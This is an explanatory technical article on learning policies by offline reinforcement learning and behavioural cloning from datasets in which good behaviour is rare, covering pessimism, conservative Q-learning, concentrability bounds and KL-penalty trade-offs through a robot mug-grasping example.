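# Learning good behaviour from data that is mostly poor: skewed datasets in offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning

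## The learning problem and the ways a dataset can be skewed

Offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning train a decision-making system from a fixed record of what people or machines did in various situations. The system does not act while it learns. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Engineers use these methods in robotics, medicine, recommendation and driving, where learning by trial and error can be slow, expensive or dangerous.

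Such logs often hold more poor behaviour than good. For example, a robot arm's log might contain 95 failed attempts to pick up a mug and 5 successful ones. Real grasping logs can be much larger. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called QT-Opt that learned to grasp from about 500,000 logged attempts. If a policy is trained on the mug log, will it behave like the failures or the successes, and does that depend on the proportion of successes or on their number?

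### The vocabulary, with the mug as the example

A *state* is what the robot can observe at one moment, here a camera image and the angles of its joints. An *action* is the motor command it issues next. The robot then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The reward is 1 when the mug leaves the table and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is one whole attempt, from the first image to the lift or the failure, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Five trajectories in the log therefore have a return of 1, and ninety-five have a return of 0. Many authors also discount rewards, multiplying one that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a lift after 50 steps counts for about 0.6.

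The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the log. It may be a mixture, for example if a crude script made ninety of the attempts and a human operator made the other ten. Jiang and Xie (2025) also call it the logging policy in their survey of the theory, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

The *value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. When the gripper is already around the handle, "close" might have a value of 0.9 and "open" a value of 0.1.

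### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats the log as a set of labelled examples, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the label. A neural network learns to predict the action from the state, usually by maximising the probability it assigns to the recorded actions. BC does not use rewards. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that the outcome depends heavily on how well the data collector performed. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) nevertheless recommends BC as a baseline and says it should work well when the data covers the states well and the examples are good.

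Suppose all 100 attempts reach the same view of the mug. In 95 of them the gripper closes 4 cm above the table, which is too high, and in 5 it closes at 1 cm. A policy that outputs probabilities fits this log best by closing too high 95 per cent of the time. A policy that outputs a single height and learns by minimising squared error fits best by choosing the average, 3.85 cm, which also misses. Adding 10,000 attempts in the same proportions would not change either result.

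BC has another weakness even when every recorded action is the best one. Levine and colleagues reproduce a result from Ross and colleagues that if the cloned policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the number of mistakes over H steps can grow in proportion to H²ε. One mistake can put the robot in a state unlike anything in the log, where the low error rate no longer holds, and further mistakes follow. If the learner could visit those new states and receive correct labels for them, the number would grow only in proportion to Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

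### Offline reinforcement learning in two steps

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) uses the rewards to try to learn a policy with a higher return than the behaviour policy achieved. The usual algorithms alternate between two steps, which *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) sets out in general form.

In *policy evaluation*, the algorithm goes through recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each one, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. In *policy improvement*, it shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values. With repetition, the reward propagates backwards through the attempt, from the lift to the closing of the gripper and then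 to the descent.

In the mug example, evaluation should give closing at 1 cm a value near 1 and closing at 4 cm a value near 0. Improvement should then choose 1 cm, even though only five attempts in a hundred closed there. In principle, the procedure ranks actions by what followed them, regardless of how common they were. Unlike copying whole trajectories, it also allows *stitching*, which means joining the good approach from one failed attempt to the good grip from another to make a path that no single trajectory contains.

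The current policy may choose an action a′ that nobody ever took in s′, and the network will still output a value for it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. The estimate can be too high or too low, but policy improvement selects the highest values and so favours overestimates. The next round of evaluation then copies the inflated number into the value of the previous state. If ten untried ways of approaching the mug are all truly worth 0, but their estimates are scattered between −0.3 and 0.3, the algorithm will settle on one near 0.3. A robot that could act would try it, drop the mug and lower the estimate, but an algorithm learning from a fixed log cannot correct the error this way.

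Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect of extrapolation error in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. One agent collected data and learned from it, while a second agent with the same algorithm learned from the same data without acting. The second agent did much worse in every trial. Another agent, trained on a million steps from an expert, failed to learn because it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others with inflated values. Plain value learning can therefore fail even when all the behaviour in the log is good, so a poor result on a skewed log is evidence about skew only if the algorithm has some protection against extrapolation error. In experiments that Levine and colleagues reproduce, the return first rose and then collapsed as training went on, and enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the collapse.

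### Pessimism and the distribution constraint

The two main remedies are *pessimism*, which gives low value estimates to actions with little evidence in the data, and a *distribution constraint*, which penalises the policy when its action frequencies differ from those in the data. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) write the objective that most algorithms share, explicitly or implicitly, as estimated return minus a penalty for leaving the data, weighted by α. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still presents these two remedies as the standard ones. A *support constraint* is looser than a distribution constraint because it allows any action found in the data, however rare, and forbids only the rest.

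Three algorithms stand behind much of the evidence on skewed data.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL). While fitting Q, CQL lowers the values of actions that are likely under the current policy and raises the values of actions in the data. If the weight α on this adjustment is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is below its true value.

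Fujimoto and Gu's TD3+BC adds a single behaviour cloning (BC) term to TD3, an existing online learning algorithm. The policy maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the action it would take in state s and a is the recorded action. A large λ gives the value estimates Q more weight, and a small one makes the method similar to BC.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), estimates the value of each state using only recorded actions, so it never has to evaluate an untried one. It does this with an asymmetric regression controlled by a parameter τ. At τ = 0.5 the estimate reflects the average recorded action, and as τ approaches 1 it moves towards the best one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between the best observed actions and the noise in small samples. IQL then trains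 the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values.

All three keep the learned policy close to the logged behaviour, and the mug log consists mostly of failures. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues call such algorithms "anchored" to the behaviour policy, which helps when an expert collected the data and may hurt when a novice did. The categories also overlap in practice. CQL is pessimistic by design, but Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* that it also implicitly ties the learned policy to the behaviour policy.

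### Three things called imbalance

Authors use the word "imbalanced" for datasets with quite different defects.

Hong, Kumar and colleagues call a log skewed when it has a few high-return trajectories and many low-return ones. This is *return skew*, and the mug log has it. Their own example is driving data that comes mostly from average drivers, with little from very good ones. They measure return skew by return positive-sided variance, the spread of returns above the mean.

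Jiang and colleagues describe *state skew*, in which some states appear in the data far more often than others. They define it with a power law, where the probability of the x-th most visited state is proportional to 1/x^η and a larger η makes the imbalance more severe. They also require that the often-visited states hold a mixture of good and bad actions while the rarely visited ones hold mostly expert actions. This second condition is an assumption that may not hold, because a robot could also reach rare states by mistake.

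*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) covers *task skew*, where a dataset has too few examples of one behaviour among several. A person might demonstrate opening a drawer many times and moving a slider only a few times, or pick up objects mostly from the left side of a table. Every demonstration may be excellent. Parekh and colleagues observe that most earlier work on imbalance addressed a separate problem, in which few demonstrations are optimal and many are suboptimal.

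Return skew can occur alone. If every attempt on the mug passes through the same states and differs only in the height at which the gripper closes, the log covers those states equally but still contains 95 failures. State skew can also occur without return skew. If all 100 grasps succeed, but each has 200 steps in the air and only three in contact with the mug, every return is 1 but the moments that decide the outcome are scarce. Task skew can also occur without poor trajectories, but it usually comes with state skew, because a robot that seldom moves the slider seldom sees it half open. In Parekh and colleagues' formal treatment, task skew always comes with state skew, because they assign each behaviour its own separate region of states. Real logs often combine all of these types of skew. A robot that keeps failing early collects many records of the start of the task and almost none of the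 end.

The distinction affects what BC can achieve. Parekh and colleagues write the cloning loss as a sum over behaviours, with each behaviour's error weighted by its share of the data. If the network were flexible enough, and the examples plentiful enough, to fit every region of states exactly, each error would be zero and the shares would not matter. They matter when capacity, data or training time runs short, because a small gain on the drawer then outweighs a large loss on the slider. Return skew within a single state is harder for the learner. Closing at 4 cm and closing at 1 cm are alternative actions in the same state, so even a perfect fit to the log reproduces them at 95 to 5.

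### Why such data is common

Good behaviour is more expensive to record because skilled operators and careful drivers are scarce. In both papers, Hong and colleagues attribute the shortage of high-return trajectories in real datasets to the expense of collecting or curating them. Exploration is a separate obstacle, because when the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an unskilled behaviour policy rarely reaches it, and the dataset contains little data near the reward.

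Safety rules have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues give the example of industrial control, where operators may rarely make certain near-optimal adjustments to key parameters but constantly make trivial, inferior ones. Jiang and Xie explain that experiments in clinical trials, education and online services can harm patients or users, and that the data can instead come from logs of normal operations. These logs reflect what the existing system or staff habitually do.

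The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline RL as attractive when exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. Good trajectories tend to be scarce under the same conditions, so skewed datasets should be most common where people most want to use offline RL. Standard benchmarks are a poor guide to this skew because, according to Jiang and colleagues, their datasets often cover the states almost uniformly and come from nearly balanced policies.

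### Share and amount

The share of good data and its absolute amount are easy to confuse because the simplest experiments change both at once. Growing the mug log from 100 attempts to 10,000 at the same success rate keeps the share at 5 per cent but raises the number of successes from 5 to 500. Adding 9,900 failures to the original log keeps the number of successes at 5 but cuts the share to 0.05 per cent. An experiment that replaces good trajectories with bad ones in a dataset of fixed size reduces both the share and the amount, so it cannot show which reduction did the harm.

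When good and bad actions compete in the same states, the policy that plain BC learns depends on the share of successes in the data. The larger log gives the same policy, estimated more precisely, and the extra failures make it worse. An ideal value learner would depend on the amount of good data instead. It would have more to estimate from with 500 successes than with 5, and the extra failures would not hurt and might even help, because they also record how the arm and the mug move. *Filtered BC* clones only the successful or highest-return trajectories, so the share of failures no longer matters, but it has just five examples to learn from.

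Actual offline RL algorithms fall somewhere between the two. Kumar and colleagues analyse the basic form of CQL in a simplified setting, where the algorithm stores a separate value for each state and action. Their analysis has one term that depends on an action's share of the data and one that depends on its count. The first is the penalty, which is α times a ratio: how often the favoured policy takes the action in a given state, divided by how often the data contains it in that state. For a policy that always closes at 1 cm, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, whether the log holds 100 attempts or 10,000. The second is sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the action's count, so going from 5 successes to 500 cuts it tenfold. The α needed for Kumar and colleagues' guarantee also falls as the data grows, so in principle a larger log permits a weaker penalty and share matters less.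 But if α is left unchanged, the penalty on the rare action does not shrink as the log accumulates successes.

The proportion of good data can also affect how the network trains. Fujimoto and colleagues note that algorithms normally sample transitions uniformly from the dataset, so each kind of transition is weighted in the loss by its frequency. If 95 per cent of the sampled transitions come from failed grasps, the network may estimate the value of successful ones badly, even when the dataset contains enough of them.

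Levine and colleagues note that if no trajectory in the dataset reaches a high-reward region, it may be impossible to discover that the region exists. When some trajectories do reach it, theorists express the coverage required in terms of *concentrability*. For a single policy, Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, defines this as the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

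## Proofs that a small share of good data can be enough

Theorists have proved, for several classes of decision problem, that a learner can find a near-optimal policy from a dataset of almost entirely poor behaviour, provided that the learner discounts estimates based on little data. In their bounds, the error depends mainly on the number of good samples, and much less on their share of the dataset. The proofs also rely on conditions that a deep network trained on robot logs does not meet.

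### Choosing among actions in a single state

The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state in which each action gives a random reward and ends the episode. Suppose the mug is always in the same pose, and the robot's log contains 10,000 attempts at twelve closing heights. The robot closed at 4 cm 9,490 times and lifted the mug in 10 per cent of those attempts. It closed at 1 cm 500 times and succeeded in 80 per cent. It tried the ten remaining heights once each, and each would work 20 per cent of the time.

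Choosing the action with the highest average reward would probably give the robot a poor grip. There is an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one of the ten single attempts succeeded. The height used in that attempt then has an average reward of 1.0, which beats the 0.8 at 1 cm, even though a grip at that height works only one time in five.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that picking the action with the highest average reward in the data can fail even when good data is plentiful. For any dataset size of at least 500 samples, they construct a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the best action makes up more than 90 per cent of the data, yet this rule earns almost 0.3 less on average than the best action. It fails because the averages of rarely tried actions fluctuate most, so one of them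 can come out highest by chance.

Their remedy is to choose the action with the highest *lower confidence bound* (LCB), which is the average reward minus a penalty b(a):

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here N(a) is the number of times the data contains action a, |A| is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted probability that some true value lies outside its interval. An action with no data gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. With twelve actions and δ = 0.01, the log gives these values:

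| Closing height | Attempts | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 9,490 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 cm | 500 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| A height that succeeded by luck | 1 | 1.00 | 1.97 | −0.97 |

The LCB rule chooses 1 cm, which accounts for only 5 per cent of the data. Jiang and Xie give a short proof that the rule works in general. If the intervals are correct, the true value of the chosen action is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the best action, a*. The loss is therefore no more than the gap between the true value of a* and its lower bound. This gap is at most 2b(a*), however uncertain the values of the other actions are.

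The rule can still fail when there are too few good samples. Suppose a log covers two heights, where 1 cm always works and 4 cm works 30 per cent of the time. With five attempts at 1 cm, the lower bound for that height is 0.23. If the log also holds 95 attempts at 4 cm, the lower bound there is 0.12 and the rule picks 1 cm. With 9,995 attempts at 4 cm, the lower bound for 4 cm rises to 0.28 and the rule switches to the worse height, because the extra data reduced the uncertainty only about 4 cm. Ten attempts at 1 cm would raise its lower bound to 0.45. If the intervals are correct, the rule would then pick 1 cm however much data there was on 4 cm, because the lower bound for 4 cm cannot exceed its true value of 0.30.

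### Concentrability for one policy and for all policies

For a bandit, the concentrability C* measures how well the data covers the best action. It equals 1/μ(a*), where μ(a*) is the probability that a sample contains that action, and it is 20 in the 10,000-attempt log. When the number of samples N is at least 8C* log(1/δ), the best action almost certainly appears at least half as often as expected, and Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain a loss of at most 2√(C* log(2|A|/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This bound is 0.25 for the 10,000-attempt log.

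With many states, the definition has to account for where a policy goes as well as what it does there. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends in state s taking action a:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Let μ(s, a) be the probability that a random transition from the dataset contains the pair (s, a). The single-policy concentrability introduced earlier, C^π, is the largest value of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs, and C* is its value for an optimal policy. All-policy concentrability is the largest C^π among the policies under consideration.

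In the original mug log, a policy that closes at 1 cm also has a concentrability of 20, but one that closes at 2 cm has infinite concentrability because nobody tried that. All-policy concentrability is therefore infinite, even though the data covers the best policy.

Older guarantees for offline RL required all-policy concentrability to be small. Jiang and Xie show that no dataset can achieve this in a deterministic tree where every sequence of H actions leads to a different state. The tree has |A|^H paths, so at least one path receives at most 1/|A|^H of the data, and all-policy concentrability is at least |A|^H. With two actions and 20 steps, that is more than a million. A dataset of expert trajectories from the same tree has a single-policy concentrability of 1 for the expert.

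### The guarantee for sequences of decisions

Rashidinejad and colleagues extend the LCB rule to problems with several steps. Their algorithm repeatedly updates the value of every recorded pair:

Q(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ × (average estimated value of the next states)

Here r̂(s, a) is the average recorded reward, and b(s, a) is again a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the pair appears. Each round uses a separate part of the dataset, so its sampling errors are independent of the values from earlier rounds. The algorithm replaces a state's value and action only when the new value is higher.

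Their theorem covers problems with finite numbers of states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and it assumes that the state-action pairs in the data are independent draws from μ. The expected loss then satisfies

E[J(π*) − J(π̂)] ≲ √( S C* / ((1 − γ)^5 N) )

J is a policy's expected discounted return, π* is the optimal policy, π̂ is the learned one, S is the number of states, and N is the number of transitions. Here ≲ omits constant and logarithmic factors.

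Poor data does little harm here because the bound on the loss counts penalties only along the optimal policy's path. With high probability, the estimated values never exceed the learned policy's true values. The loss is then at most twice the total penalty along that path, plus a small remainder from stopping after finitely many rounds. A state-action pair (s, a) on the path appears about Nμ(s, a) times in the data, and μ(s, a) is at least d*(s, a)/C*, where d*(s, a) is the share of time the optimal policy spends at that pair. Averaging penalties of size √(C*/(N d*)) over the path gives at most √(S C*/N), leaving out factors of 1 − γ.

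### From the share of good data to the number of good samples

Suppose that a share p of the transitions comes from the optimal policy and the rest from anything else. If ν is the distribution of the rest,

μ(s, a) = p d*(s, a) + (1 − p) ν(s, a) ≥ p d*(s, a)

so d*(s, a)/μ(s, a) is at most 1/p for every pair. The theorem needs only an upper limit on this ratio, and putting 1/p in place of C* turns the bound into √( S / ((1 − γ)^5 pN) ). The product pN is the expected number of good transitions. One million transitions of which 1 per cent are good, and 10,000 transitions that are all good, both give pN = 10,000 and so the same value in this bound, apart from a logarithm of N.

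The ratio can also be lower than 1/p. When a failed attempt passes through the same approach as a successful one, its transitions add to the counts for the state-action pairs they share, which helps to estimate part of the optimal path.

A real log fits the derivation only if, among other conditions, the share of good data is measured in transitions rather than attempts. Suppose five successful attempts take 50 steps each and 95 failures run to a limit of 200 steps. Successes then make up 5 per cent of the attempts but only 1.3 per cent of the transitions. The long failures reduce the share of good transitions but not their number, which is still 250.

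The weights can also differ, because d* discounts later steps, while a log usually counts each step once. For attempts of 200 steps and γ = 0.99, this can double the limit on C* from 1/p to 2/p, whatever the share. The theorem also assumes that steps are independent, but steps from the same attempt depend on one another. Jiang and Xie treat independence as a standard simplification and note that trajectory data needs a more careful argument.

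The difference is larger when each attempt mixes good and bad actions. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the best action with probability 0.9 at every step, and any mistake leaves the good path permanently. Only 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, of attempts are still on the path after 50 steps, so the last state-action pair on it has a ratio of about 194. A high rate of correct single actions therefore does not guarantee the limit of 1/p, which holds when complete runs, or transitions from them, come from the optimal policy.

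### Where the share still matters

Datasets with equal numbers of good transitions can still give different errors, and the 10,000 purely good transitions are the better dataset here. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a second bound for C* extremely close to 1, S/((1 − γ)^4 N), which falls in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

Contextual bandits make the size of this effect easier to see. These problems have many states, but each decision ends at once and has no influence on the next state. There the LCB rule's error is of order

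√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N

and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The second term comes from states in which the data never contains the best action. Setting C* = 1/p, with 50 states and the number of good samples fixed at 10,000, gives the following values. Constants and logarithms are missing, so the column is useful only for comparing rows.

| Share of good data | Total samples | Order of the error |
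|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 11,111 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.068 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.070 |
| 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 0.071 |

The order of the error rises fourteenfold between the first row and the 1 per cent row, and nearly all of that increase happens before good data becomes a small minority. Diluting the good data from 10 per cent of the dataset to 0.1 per cent has almost no further effect. A learner given pure expert data only has to copy what it sees, but once the data includes other actions, it has to use noisy rewards to tell good from bad. The number of good samples then largely determines its error.

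Copying is also the best method in a narrow range of cases. In a single-state bandit where the best action makes up more than half of the data, the error from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially with N, much faster than the error of LCB. This advantage disappears with several states. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct contextual bandits in which the loss from choosing the most common action in every state never falls below C* − 1. With C* = 1.1, about 91 per cent of the data is good, but the remaining 9 per cent can concentrate in a tenth of the states, where bad actions then outnumber good ones. The error of the LCB rule still goes to zero in these bandits as the data grows.

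### What the bounds say about sample size

Each upper bound above limits the error of one algorithm on every problem that meets its conditions. A lower bound, as Che explains, gives the amount of data that every algorithm needs on the hardest of those problems. For bandits with C* of at least 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(C*/N), which matches the LCB rule's upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. If the best action makes up a share p of the data, no method can guarantee an error much below 1/√(pN), so in the worst case no amount of poor data can substitute for good samples.

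Many real problems are easier than the hardest cases, where actions have nearly equal rewards and telling them apart takes many samples. In the two-height example, ten good attempts were enough because the heights differed so much in quality.

For longer tasks, the bounds mainly establish how the error scales. With 50 states, γ = 0.9 and 10,000 good transitions, the general upper bound is about 22 even without its constants. The highest possible return is 10, so the bound guarantees nothing at this sample size. The corresponding lower bound, for a 1 per cent share, is of order 2. The sample sizes implied by the two bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 here. Rashidinejad and colleagues expect a finer penalty and lower-variance estimates would remove the gap.

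### Large state spaces

A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so a robot cannot keep a separate count for each state. It needs a function class F, a set of candidate value functions such as all those that a certain network can represent. Jiang and Xie present a pessimistic guarantee for this setting:

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √( C_cp log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from, and π_cp is any comparison policy in Π. C_cp is the concentrability of π_cp, n is the number of transitions, V_max is the largest possible return, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The sizes of F and Π replace the number of states. If a share p of the data follows π_cp, the error again depends on pn. The comparison policy need not be optimal, so the result still applies to the best policy the log covers well, even if the log contains no perfect behaviour.

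The algorithm keeps every function in F that is nearly consistent with the recorded rewards and next states. For each policy, it finds the lowest return that any remaining function predicts, then chooses the policy whose lowest prediction is highest. The bound requires F to contain the true value function of every policy in Π, a condition called *realizability*. F must also satisfy *Bellman completeness* for the comparison policy, meaning that computing reward plus discounted next value from any function in F must give another function in F.

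Bellman completeness is hard to achieve by making a model bigger. Adding functions to the class F preserves realizability, but the Bellman update of each new function must also be in F. Without completeness, even estimating the value of a single policy can fail. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the standard iterative method diverges even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter linear class that contains the correct value function.

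That example concerns one method, but other results rule out every algorithm. Che lists combinations of conditions and whether a polynomial amount of data is enough under each. Polynomial here means that the amount grows no faster than a power of the horizon, the number of features, the number of actions and the inverse of the permitted error. In the table, a *linear MDP* is a problem whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

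| What the function class satisfies | Policies the data covers | How the data arises | Polynomial data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability for all policies | All | Any distribution | No |
| Realizability for all policies | All | Trajectories of a behaviour policy | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | All | Any distribution | Yes |
| Linear MDP | One | Trajectories of a behaviour policy | Yes |
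| Realizability for one policy | One | Trajectories of a behaviour policy | No |

Foster and colleagues proved the result in the first row, where coverage is excellent and the class contains every value function the learner might need. In such a problem, a larger share of good data would not fix a failure to learn. People usually hope that some trajectories in a skewed log follow a good policy and that the network can represent that policy's values. The last row is closer to this case, and it is also intractable in general. These are worst-case results, and a given robot task may have structure that makes it easier.

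Structure in the function class can also relax the coverage requirement. Jiang and Xie show that, for linear function classes, the data need only cover the relevant directions in feature space, so the bound can be finite even when some state-action pairs on the good path never appear in the log. Poor trajectories can then help if their features resemble those of good ones.

### Why a deep network with a fixed penalty falls outside the theorems

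The LCB guarantees require a valid uncertainty estimate for each state-action pair. Counts provide one in a small table, and linear regression has a formula for it, but Jiang and Xie note that such estimates are difficult to obtain for neural networks. A common substitute applies the linear formula to the network's last layer, treated as a fixed set of features, which loses the guarantee. The algorithm that searches over consistent value functions doesn't use counts, but its nested minimisation and maximisation is hard to tune with neural networks. Practical versions instead update the values by the usual step-by-step method, which the proof does not cover.

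Penalties for leaving the behaviour policy also differ from the ones in the proofs. A common one is the logarithm of the ratio between the learned policy's probability for an action and the behaviour policy's. According to Jiang and Xie, limiting this ratio at each step controls only the product of the ratios along a trajectory, and a ratio of 2 per step becomes 1,024 after ten steps. The logarithm also penalises large ratios only weakly, since a ratio of 1,000 gives a penalty of just 6.9.

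The tabular algorithm chooses the best action in each state independently, but a separate policy network shares weights across states, so reducing its errors in some states may increase them in others. Training gives more weight to common states, which in a skewed log can be states that the good policy seldom visits. Jiang and Xie describe handling such policy classes efficiently as an open problem.

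The size of the penalty also matters. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in a bandit, the LCB rule approaches choosing the most common action as the penalty's scale grows, and choosing the action with the highest average as it shrinks. They prove that no single scale gives the best possible rate both when C* is 1.5 and when it is 6. In contextual bandits with at least two states, one scale works for every mixture, but the penalty still shrinks as an action's count rises, so an action with 10,000 samples gets practically the same penalty whether it makes up all of the data or 1 per cent of it. By contrast, in the penalty that Kumar and colleagues analyse for conservative Q-learning, the ratio for a policy that always takes that action is 1 in the first dataset and 100 in the second.

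## How a penalty for leaving the data favours common actions

A penalty based on an action's share of the log can strongly suppress rare good actions, as a few small examples show. The simplest is behavioural cloning (BC), which results when the penalty completely outweighs the value estimates.

### What a cloned mixture earns

Suppose 5 per cent of the trajectories in a log have a return of 100 and the other 95 per cent have a return of 0. A policy that reproduces the log's action frequencies in every state will earn about 5 per attempt, the log's average return.

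Hong and colleagues explain why by treating the log as data from a mixture of behaviour policies, with one policy drawn at the start of each attempt and followed to the end. The mixture's expected return is the weighted average of the policies' returns, 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5. The cloned policy depends only on the current state, so it in effect makes a new draw at every step. It still visits each state-action pair as often as the mixture does. If each state belongs to only one step of the task, this can be shown step by step, because the same state and action frequencies at one step produce the same state frequencies at the next. Expected return depends only on how often a policy visits each pair and the reward for that pair, so the two returns are equal. Hong and colleagues cite theorems that extend the result to any problem with a discount factor below 1.

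The clone's individual attempts can still differ from those in the log. Suppose a task has two steps, each good action earns 50, and every trajectory passes through the same two states. Experts choose the good action at both steps and novices at neither. The clone chooses it 5 per cent of the time at each step, so it earns 100 in 0.25 per cent of attempts, 50 in 9.5 per cent and nothing in the rest, which still averages 5.

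This assumes a perfect fit to the frequencies. A clone trained on limited data makes mistakes of its own. A clone that always takes the most common action earns 0 here.

### One state and two actions

Now let the learner use values. In one state, a good action is worth 1 and makes up 5 per cent of the data, and a bad action is worth 0 and makes up the other 95 per cent. Write μ(a) for an action's share of the data in that state and π(a) for its probability under the learned policy. A common measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they match:

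KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a)/μ(a) )

The learner maximises expected value minus α times this divergence:

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln( π(a)/μ(a) )

The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant λ to the derivative. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

Q(a) − α( ln(π(a)/μ(a)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

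and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ μ(a) exp( Q(a)/α )

The best policy therefore weights each action by its frequency in the data, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), describes many offline RL algorithms as built on this solution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

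At α = 1, the good action has weight 0.05 × e = 0.136 and the bad one 0.95, so the good action gets probability 0.136/1.086, or 0.125. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Penalty weight α | Good share 5% | Good share 1% | Good share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (cloning) | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.742 | 0.355 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.957 |

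### The break-even rule

Dividing one action's probability by the other's removes the normalising constant. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to find when two options become equally likely. In the present example, the good action becomes the more likely one when

Q(good) − Q(bad) > α ln( μ(bad)/μ(good) )

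At a 5 per cent share, the value gap must exceed α ln(19), or 2.94α, so with a gap of 1, α must be below 0.34. At a 1 per cent share, the gap must exceed α ln(99), or 4.60α, so with a gap of 1, α must be below 0.22.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulation. Two outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the first was about 6.7 times as common in the starting policy. The rule predicts that the more probable output changes at α = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The optimised policy gave the higher probability to the common output at α = 0.15 and to the better one at α = 0.10.

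The rule does not depend on the number of samples, so a log a hundred times larger with the same proportions has the same break-even point. The good action's share of the data enters only through a logarithm. To take the good action 99 per cent of the time, the policy needs α below about 0.133 when the share is 5 per cent and below about 0.087 when it is 0.1 per cent, so a share fifty times smaller requires a penalty only about a third weaker.

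The problem is worse when the actions differ little in value. If the good action is better by only 0.02 and makes up 5 per cent of the data, α must be below 0.007 for it to become the more likely choice. If two actions are equally good, no choice of α changes their relative frequency, so a grip that is 49 times rarer than an equally good one remains so.

Some algorithms cap the divergence instead of penalising it. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a cap limits how much the learned policy's return can exceed the behaviour policy's. In the two-action state, a cap of 0.02 lets the good action's probability rise from 0.05 to only about 0.10. Always taking the good action would require a divergence of ln(20), or about 3.0.

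### Other penalties depend on the share differently

The logarithm is specific to this penalty. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers an action's value by α(π(a)/μ(a) − 1) in the simplified analysis that Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) repeat in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*. A policy that maximises expected value minus the average of this reduction over its own actions follows a much harsher rule for rare actions.

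Reversing the KL divergence so that it averages over the data's actions instead of the policy's has the opposite effect. This version corresponds to adding a BC loss. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its solution, π(a) = αμ(a)/(Λ − Q(a)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table gives the value gap, as a multiple of α, at which the good action reaches a probability of one half.

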